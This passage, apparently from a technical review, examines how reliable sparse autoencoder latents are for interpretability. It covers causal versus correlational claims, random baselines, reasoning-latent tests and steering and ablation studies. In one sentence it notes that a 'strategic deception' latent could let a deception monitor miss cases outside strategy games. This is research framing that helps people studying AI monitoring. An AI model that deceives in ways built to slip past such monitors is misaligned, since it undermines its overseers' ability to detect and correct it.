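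Even high consistency between runs wouldn't show that the latents are correct. Song and colleagues treat consistency as a proxy for correctness because the two rose together in their simulations, but those simulations didn't include features that imply one another. Absorption and the mixing caused by a low L0 come from the training objective, so they can appear in every run. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, which may have inflated the similarity that another group found between latents in neighbouring layers.

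## Structure in the data and structure the model uses

Even if every training run produced the same latents, those latents could represent patterns that the language model does not use. Activations depend on the input text, which contains many more regularities than a model of limited size can learn to use.

### Two claims about a latent

Suppose a latent fires on many of the prompts that a chatbot refuses to answer. The correlational claim is that the latent fires when a refusal is coming. The causal claim is that the output depends on the latent, so that raising or lowering its value would make refusals more or less common. If $f$ is the latent's value and $y$ is the output, the two claims are

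$$p(y\mid f>0)\ne p(y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(f:=v))\ne p(y)$$

The "do" notation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that an experimenter sets the latent to the value $v$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The correlational claim can be true when the causal claim is false. For example, rude wording might activate the latent and also lead the model to refuse through a separate mechanism. The latent would then predict refusals, but changing its value would not affect them.

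SAE training can't distinguish these cases. The basic loss consists of the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, and neither term involves the output $y$ or the layers that produce it. Replacing every later layer with random weights would leave the activations at this layer unchanged, so training from the same starting point would produce exactly the same SAE.

An SAE's reconstruction loss favors directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along a direction that later layers don't use and a variance of 1 along a direction that they amplify. Omitting the unused direction adds 100 to the average squared error, while omitting the amplified one adds only 1. An SAE with too few latents therefore tends to represent the unused direction. Activations carry some indirect information about which directions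 later layers use, because training the language model adjusted its earlier layers to produce activations that are useful to later ones. But the reconstruction loss does not separate that information from everything else in the activations.

### What different kinds of evidence support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's three levels of causal questions to sort claims about language models, with refusal as the example.

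| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | This layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
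| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work in other cases |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level. Joshi and colleagues place the SAE loss and automatic labels at the level of association. A low loss means the latents describe the activations well, and an accurate label predicts when a latent fires. Ablation and steering provide evidence at the level of intervention, but several directions may change the same behaviour.

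In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Some researchers use these words loosely, so the result is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

Others think interpretability can do without such causal claims. Nanda and colleagues propose choosing test tasks that resemble the real goal and judging a method by its results on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the method has found structure that also holds elsewhere. They give the example of classifiers built on SAE latents, which have failed when the data changed. They see this as a reason to improve SAEs and their evaluation, not to abandon them. Testing on varied data would reveal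 many such failures without any causal theory, but a causal account becomes more valuable when nobody can test the situation that matters in advance.

### Four ways to mistake the data for the model

Some researchers doubt that activations alone can reveal how a model works. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of what happens at one layer. Features of the model are the units that make its whole computation simplest to describe, with as few connections as possible between earlier and later units. Four thought experiments show how the two can differ.

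In one example, a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The model's computation doesn't use this relationship; it might, for instance, just compute $2x+3y$. Its activations still trace out the curve, so an SAE can tile the curve with latents such as "$x$ near 4 and $y$ near 1". These latents would fire reliably and have accurate labels, but the model does nothing special with the regions they describe.

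The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* applies the same worry to language models. In one hypothetical case, a model never saw Wikipedia during training, but someone trains an SAE on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format because the format is common in that text, even though the model never learned to represent it. In another, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games has a latent for "strategic deception", but the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor based on the latent could miss deception outside those games.

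In another thought experiment, activations lie on a curve in ten dimensions, and later layers work with 100 directions that divide some crucial stretches of the curve finely and the rest coarsely. An SAE with 500 latents could divide the same curve evenly and reconstruct it very well. Few of its latents would match the model's directions, because the activations don't show which stretches matter to later layers.

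In the third case, the familiar example of colours and shapes, sparsity can favour a latent for "blue square" even if later layers read colour and shape separately. An objective that favoured separate latents wouldn't solve the problem, because another model might have identical activations and differ only in that its later layers use "blue square" as a unit.

The last example is a calculation that requires several neurons. Suppose a layer has ten neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and so on up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-9)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer adds the first neuron's value to twice the sum of the others. The result is exactly $x^2$ for whole numbers from 0 to 10 and approximately $x^2$ in between. For $x=3$, the neurons' values are (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), and the result is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

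The output depends only on the activation's component along (1, 2, 2, …, 2), so the nine dimensions orthogonal to it have no effect. For example, adding (2, −1, 0, …, 0) to the activation changes it to (5, 1, 1, 0, …, 0), but the output is still 9. In an SAE's reconstruction loss, that change would be a squared error of 5. An SAE trained on these activations would probably learn latents for different ranges of $x$ and miss the one direction that the model uses.

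If there is only one function, its direction can be found from the output weights. Finding the directions is much harder if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each of which uses ten neurons. An average neuron then takes part in 20 functions, and the functions' subspaces overlap. The SAE's latents might still look meaningful, since each would tend to fire when a particular function is in use, but their connections to the next layer would be complicated and hard to interpret.

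### Objections to the thought experiments

Critics reply that researchers can check whether a latent matters by changing its value and observing the output. The argument's proponents accept that this provides some evidence, but a latent that only roughly matches a feature of the model will also affect the output, and researchers don't know exactly what effect the feature itself should have. A good test for features of the model would be useful because it would let researchers compare methods of finding them.

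Another objection is that a readable description is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. If an SAE has latents for "blue square" and "blue circle", researchers can combine their effects on later layers to learn the effect of "blue". The proponents answer that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe an activation exactly, and that the SAE was supposed to find the right units without a study of later layers. But the comparison with neurons goes too far, because knowing that a model represents blue squares is a better starting point than a list of neuron values nobody can read.

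One commenter pointed out that the gradient gives the direction that matters in the $x^2$ example, since the gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons is always (1, 2, 2, …, 2). But this supports the original argument, because the gradient contains information about the next layer that the activations lack.

Critics also objected that an explanation has to include the data as well as the weights, because two classifiers with identical weights could be safe or dangerous depending on what kinds of input they separate. This objection is a good reason to study activations and later computation together, and it doesn't conflict with the four examples.

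The proponents concede that SAE training doesn't always favour latents for combinations of colour and shape, because separate latents can be sparser when many things are present at once. With three colours and three shapes, six separate latents are active, compared with nine if a latent activates for every combination. (Three combined latents could still be enough if all the strengths are equal, by pairing each colour with a different shape.) The proponents still claim that the sparsest description may not be the one the model uses. They also accept that methods trained on several layers can have some of the same problems, and that they have no conclusive argument against studying activations. Their examples show that these failures are possible, but don't establish how often they occur in real models.

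### SAEs on models with random weights

If SAE latents reveal what a language model has learned, an SAE should produce much worse results on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of several versions of each model:

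- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors for individual tokens
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared

The noise version served as a control. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to predict whether the latent fired on marked tokens in passages of text. For Pythia-6.9B, the prediction scores for the trained and random models overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. On other measures, such as reconstruction error, the trained and random models were also often closer to each other than to the control.

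A random model still processes each token consistently. The word "Monday" always enters with the same embedding, so later activations contain a trace of it that an SAE can find and a labeller can easily describe. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random weights needn't destroy such structure. If an activation is

$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}+\text{noise}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is sparse, multiplying it by any matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

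$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}+\text{transformed noise}$$

A random network can preserve sparsity in its inputs, keeping the same sparse values but representing them along new directions. Small random networks also made their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity explains more of the result in language models.

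However, the latents differed in sophistication. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In random models it stayed low because the latents mostly responded to one token or a few. The standard scores did not reflect this difference, since a description such as "the word Monday" can score highly.

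A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* cited replies by researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. In the commenter's summary, the results are valid, but the automatic labelling procedure partly explains them. That narrows the conclusion but doesn't restore confidence in the scores, because researchers use such procedures to judge SAEs.

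Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because concepts in text are often rare, so an SAE can find sparse structure even before the model has processed the text. A chess concept such as a knight fork may not be sparse in the same way.

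The experiment shows that a high average label score is weak evidence of learned computation. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. The SAE arguably described the random model correctly, since such a model mostly passes on information about individual tokens.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

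- In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder directions stay random, while the SAE learns the firing thresholds and the decoder.

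Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe a latent, then had a separate copy use the description to predict which of 100 passages activated that latent. The probing test measured how well a single latent could identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. For causal editing, they trained a mask to select latents, then copied the values of those latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language Parisians speak.

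In the summary by Korznikov and colleagues, a baseline scores 0.87 on interpretability and the trained SAE scores 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The results for BatchTopK show that the baseline scores for probing and causal editing come from different SAEs.

| SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
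| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines are better described as competitive with the trained SAE than as equal to it, because no single baseline matches it on every measure. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on each measure, covering two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

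The editing test was also uninformative in some settings, so near-ties there between trained SAEs and baselines mostly show that the test isn't working well. The test's score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One Llama baseline that reconstructed none of the variance scored 0.485, while the trained SAE scored 0.527.

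The soft-frozen baseline is not fully random, because its latents could still learn a large component of a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed directions have a negligible chance of including a given feature's exact direction, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.31 with another direction, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

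The fully frozen decoder's directions cannot change during training, so its probing score is stronger evidence. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The encoder can also learn when each latent should fire, even though the decoder direction is random. The probing test therefore gives little evidence about decoder directions, which researchers use to steer with a latent.

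Groups of SAE latents may matter more than single ones. Korznikov and colleagues partially tested this by giving the probe five latents. On Gemma's layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80, a larger gap than with one latent. They still regard this advantage as small, but it is consistent with the idea that training distributes structure across latents in a useful way.

To check feature recovery directly, the researchers also generated activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE architectures reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered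 99.9 per cent and the other three recovered almost none.

This test was hard because the number of active features was a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7 per cent for active latents in the Gemma SAEs. TopK's success also shows that recovery was possible in the simpler case, but TopK had no similar advantage over its random baselines on real activations.

The researchers call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. A trained SAE could get its scores by finding the model's features, even if a baseline gets similar scores in another way. The baselines show that we can't tell from the scores alone whether the SAE has found those features. They are also a useful minimum standard for new architectures, because clearly beating all three would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone.

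### Latents that appear to represent reasoning

Random baselines test the scores that researchers use to judge whole dictionaries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the labels of particular latents. To find "reasoning features", researchers often compare step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and pick the latents whose values differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so this method would pick a latent for those phrases even if it didn't track reasoning.

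Ma and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why sparsity might favour such latents. They write an activation as

$$\mathbf{h}=a\,\mathbf{v}_1+b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that varies between different pieces of reasoning. The variation is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. If the dictionary consists of these $k$ orthogonal directions, an L1 penalty of strength λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero.

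In an invented example with $a=b=1$ and λ = 0.4, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so the cue keeps 64 per cent of its squared length. If the rest of the reasoning signal is spread over four directions, it keeps about 50 per cent on average. If it is spread over 100, a typical coefficient is only 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, and just over 1 per cent remains. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They present this only as motivation for their experiments, because a trained SAE may not use the directions the calculation assumes.

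The experiments cover 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, sometimes with the words that usually come before them. This produced a statistically significant increase in the latent's value in 45 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the combination.

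That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Across the 14 combinations in the main results, 23 to 66 per cent of latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. A few words are therefore enough to activate many supposed reasoning latents, but some others respond only slightly.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 latents that the inserted tokens had not activated. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each might be detecting and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the latent's activation to at least half its highest value on the original reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but lowered the activation below 5 per cent of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find them.

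None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks". They fired on text that contained these phrases but no reasoning, and did not fire on solutions paraphrased to remove them. This is strong evidence that the original comparison does not justify labelling the latents "reasoning".

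The criteria are strict, however. A latent has to pass repeated searches for exceptions, and a language model makes the final judgement from the evidence. Because every latent failed, the results don't show how reliably the procedure would recognise a real reasoning feature. A latent that tracked one kind of reasoning, such as checking a sum, might also fail if a paraphrase changed how the solution did the check.

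Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many latents, or that a single latent may mix a verbal cue with part of the reasoning process. Also, if writing "wait" makes a model more likely to check its work, a latent for "wait" could influence its reasoning even though "reasoning" would be the wrong label. The insertion and paraphrase tests measure which texts activate a latent, so they can show that a label is wrong but not whether the model uses the latent. They also use text written in advance, and the model's activations may differ when it works through a problem itself.

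## What happens when latents are ablated, steered or patched

Activations alone can't show which latents a model uses, so researchers also change latents while the model is running, mostly by ablation, steering or patching, and measure how the output changes.

Ablation removes a latent's contribution to the activation. Researchers run the model up to the SAE's layer, encode the activation to get the latent's value $f_i$, subtract $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ and run the remaining layers on the result. In the French contract example, where the activation is (4, 3, 0), ablating the legal latent gives (0, 3, 0). If the output changes, then on that prompt the output depended on the removed vector. This doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own units, because the vector may contain parts of several features.

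Steering sets a latent to a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure that Templeton and colleagues used. It first records the SAE's reconstruction error, then replaces $f_i$ with $\alpha$, decodes, and adds the error back, so that the SAE's inaccuracies don't affect the output. The new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}+(\alpha-f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Successful steering shows that the direction can produce a behaviour at strength $\alpha$, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, especially if $\alpha$ is far above the latent's usual values.

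Patching copies a latent's value from one run of the model to another. An English contract might produce the activation (4, 0, 0), with the French latent at zero. Copying that zero into the run on the French contract turns (4, 3, 0) into (4, 0, 0). If the model then continues in English, the latent accounts for at least part of the difference in the model's output on the two prompts. Patching uses values that occur on real text, although the combination of latents may be new to the model.

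### Reading and steering with different vectors

The best vector for detecting a feature is often not the best one for changing it. Suppose a model stores two features along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with strengths $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathbf{x}=a\,(1,\,0)+b\,(0.6,\,0.8)$$

Adding (1, 0) raises $a$ by 1 and leaves $b$ unchanged. But if a later layer estimates $b$ by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), its estimate rises by 0.6.

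Reading $a$ without interference from $b$ requires the vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. This vector would be poor for steering, because adding it to the activation raises $a$ by about 1.56 and lowers $b$ by about 0.94.

A later layer could also read $b$ with the vector (0, 1.25), and adding (1, 0) would then not change its reading. The side effects of steering therefore depend on how later layers read the activation, and an SAE's decoder directions don't contain that information.

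### Interventions that worked as the labels predicted

The best-known steering results come from Templeton and colleagues' 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed value, the model claimed to be the bridge. Another latent fired on errors in computer code. Raising it made the model predict an error message for a correct program, while setting it far below zero made the model treat a faulty program as if it worked. These effects matched the latents' labels, and the second latent covers a fairly abstract property. But these are selected examples at extreme values, so they don't show how often a latent's effect matches its label.

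Samuel Marks and colleagues went beyond single latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also from 2024. They looked for small sets of latents that together account for a behaviour, along with the connections between them. Ablating every latent in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If $m$ is the output of interest, setting latent $i$ to zero changes it by approximately

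$$-\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,f_i$$

The estimate can fail when $m$ has levelled off. If $m$ rises with $f_i$ until $f_i=1$ and then stays constant, the gradient at $f_i=5$ is zero, even though ablating the latent would reduce $m$. Marks and colleagues therefore also used a slower method that averages the gradient over several points between the original and ablated states.

Marks and colleagues tested ablation on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. In its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They inspected the latents that most affected the classifier and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. With Pythia-70M, accuracy on balanced data rose from roughly 60 to nearly 90 per cent. This is better evidence for the usefulness of labels than the Golden Gate example, because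 people chose the latents by their apparent meaning and the task had correct answers.

A successful intervention still needs to be compared with a baseline. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, an SAE whose decoder directions stayed close to random ones edited facts as well as a trained SAE did.

### Steering against simple baselines

Most early steering studies didn't compare SAEs with simpler methods on a wide range of concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned each concept from up to 144 short texts, half of which contained it. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts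 with it.

In the steering tests, the model responded to ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. A single zero makes the score zero, which means a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

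Averaged over the four layers, SAE latents scored about 0.17 at steering, difference in means 0.24 and a simple prompt 0.89. SAE latents also detected concepts poorly, with an average AUC of about 0.70, compared with 0.94 for difference in means. Linear probes were among the best detectors but scored only about 0.10 at steering. The two-feature calculation suggests why, since a probe is trained only to detect the concept and may end up with a vector like (1, −0.75).

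Poor labels explain much of the detection result. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the latent that best detected each concept, the average AUC rose to about 0.92, but steering didn't improve. A latent that reliably detects a concept may be the wrong one for producing it.

### Why a label may not predict an effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, give each latent two scores based on the tokens that its decoder direction should promote. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they match the model's output during steering with that latent. Steering worked much better with latents that had high output scores, while latents with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.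 The researchers report that excluding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. They tested only residual-stream latents from Gemma 2 models, and steered with one latent at a time.

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a latent, which can differ from the tokens it promotes in the model's output. For example, the base64 latent fires on digits but hardly promotes them.

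Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the weights to examine both what activates a latent and what the latent affects. They compare its encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens likely to activate it. They also find the tokens that the latent promotes, and multiply its decoder direction through the weights of the next attention layer to see whether it changes where a position attends or how much attention that position receives.

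By Liu and Deng's criteria, only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of output tokens. The share depends on thresholds they set by inspection, but the differences between layers are more robust. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in early layers activate on particular input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent group of output tokens, while more than half of the latents in the last layer do.

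They checked these predictions by ablation. In each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 latents that promote a coherent group of tokens and ablated each one on the prompt that activates it most. The logit of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control latents of similar strength. Latents that the weights linked to attention also had much larger effects on attention than their controls. A label such as "legal terms" would leave out a latent's role in directing attention, and someone who measured only the promoted tokens could wrongly conclude that the latent does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also studies latents through their downstream effects.

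### Choosing better latents

If steering fails because researchers choose the wrong latents, better selection should help. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums. Users had tagged the posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags by how often each latent fired in a post, dropped latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all latents.

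The selected latents came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Their result shows that some SAE latents steer well. AxBench tested the harder task of steering towards any concept on a list, and someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among the 50 best pairs.

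Choosing latents by statistics alone has a similar problem. Many methods rank latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that this isn't the best choice. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour often steered about as well as the top-ranked ones. The study links this to feature splitting, because a ranking can miss some of the narrow latents that share a concept.

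### Side effects on other concepts

AxBench evaluates one concept at a time, so a steering vector can score well while changing other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured these side effects with sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as science or fantasy. They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for 382,884 of these sentences.

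Each concept was spread over many latents, and classifiers kept improving until they had at least ten of them, but most latents responded to only one concept. From these correlations, Mueller and colleagues expected steering with a latent to affect mainly its own concept.

In one study, researchers used gradients to find the latent with the most influence on each concept, then set it to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the model's last layer measured how the probability of every concept changed. Steering raised the probability of the target concept but also changed the probabilities of unrelated concepts. The study's selectivity score divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The average score for ReLU and TopK SAEs was between 0.25 and 0.32.

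A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "negative sentiment", so the average side effect was about half the size of the intended effect. Some latents were much more selective, with scores around 1.

The effects were nearly additive, however. If one latent raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and another by 3, steering with both should raise them by 4. Sums like this predicted the combined effects with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. A researcher who has measured each latent's side effects could therefore predict what a pair will do, even though neither latent is selective. The experiment covered only four concepts in artificial sentences, and it relied on probes rather than text the models wrote.

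Overlapping directions could cause some of these side effects. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper limit on how far overlap can distort an intervention, assuming that the model reads each latent by taking the dot product with its decoder direction. If researchers change latent $j$ by $\delta$, the part of the limit that depends on the intervention is proportional to

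$$\delta^2\sum_{k\ne j}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_k,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The sum is 0.36 for the two directions in the earlier example, but in a large dictionary many tiny overlaps add up. The Welch bound implies that for $m$ latents in $n$ dimensions the sum must average at least $m/n-1$. For 65,536 latents in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, that is about 27, however well training spreads the directions. Most of the individual overlaps would be very small, though, and may not affect later layers.

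Miller and colleagues retrained an SAE of this size with a penalty on overlap, froze its decoder, and fine-tuned Gemma to work with it. They then swapped first-name latents for others while the model solved mathematical problems. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the correct answer, 624. They report that stronger penalties made such swaps cleaner without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard mathematics test. Because they also changed the language model, the result shows how to build a model that is easier to edit but provides little evidence about the directions that the original Gemma uses.

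### Latents for single tokens

Latents that respond to a single token should be the easiest to test, because their meaning is hardly in doubt. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents from six models for this kind. They ablated the ones they found at 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE separately, and measured the logit of each latent's token wherever the latent fired. At 178 of these layers, the logit fell significantly more than it did for control latents of similar strength.

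Most of the effects were small. The average drop was 0.52 for latents that respond to numbers (reducing the odds of the token by about 40 per cent), 0.22 for function words such as "the", and 0.06 for ordinary nouns (about 6 per cent). These effects are much smaller than those Liu and Deng found, but the tests differed. Liu and Deng used the prompt that activated each latent most and the token that it promoted most. Cho and colleagues averaged over ordinary text, and often measured the chance that a word would appear again immediately after the model had read it. There is no particular reason to expect a latent that recognises "Monday" to make a second "Monday" more likely.

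In Gemma 2 2B, ablating latents in the last quarter of the layers reduced the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating latents in the first quarter. Early ablations disturbed the layers between the ablated latent and the output far more than late ones did, so measuring only the final output can underestimate an early latent's effect.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the activation still pointed to the token after a latent was ablated. With Llama Scope SAEs, the token stayed within twice its previous rank for 96 to 98 per cent of latents, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2. Other latents in Llama Scope evidently carry much of the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained, but the two collections were trained on different language models, so the comparison can't separate the SAE's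 influence from the model's. Either explanation is a reason to repeat ablation tests after switching to another SAE.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent can point along a feature's direction without responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows this in a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the model, one good and one deliberately poor, and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction.

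In the good SAE, all 22 features matched a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Two of those latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In the poor SAE, the same was true of 3 of the 18 latents that passed the threshold. Bal also reports that 77 per cent of latents were inert in an earlier run, but that counts all 22 matched pairs, and only one of the 17 inert latents had passed the threshold.

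The two cases in the good SAE arose because the toy model stores some features in opposite directions and Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine. Feature 8's best match was therefore a latent pointing almost exactly the opposite way, which fired for feature 1 instead. This latent is useless for detecting feature 8 but works very well for steering towards it. Pushing the latent below zero produced feature 8 and affected it 310 times as much as the average other feature.

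This example clearly shows the gap between reading and steering, but it is partly due to the matching rule. A rule that took the sign into account would have rejected the pair, and might have found another latent that does fire for feature 8. Bal also ran the test on an SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real SAEs.

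### When a failed intervention misleads

A model may use the feature named in a latent's label even if ablating that latent has no effect. The latent may be redundant. For example, if a later layer needs only one of two active latents, ablating either one changes nothing, but ablating both does. Absorption can also cause a null result, since ablating the "starts with S" latent has no effect on words where it is already inactive.

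Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another often increased its contribution and restored part of the lost output. If the same happens after a latent is ablated, the change in the final output understates the latent's normal role. Researchers can detect this by measuring the effect at intermediate layers or by holding later components at their original values.

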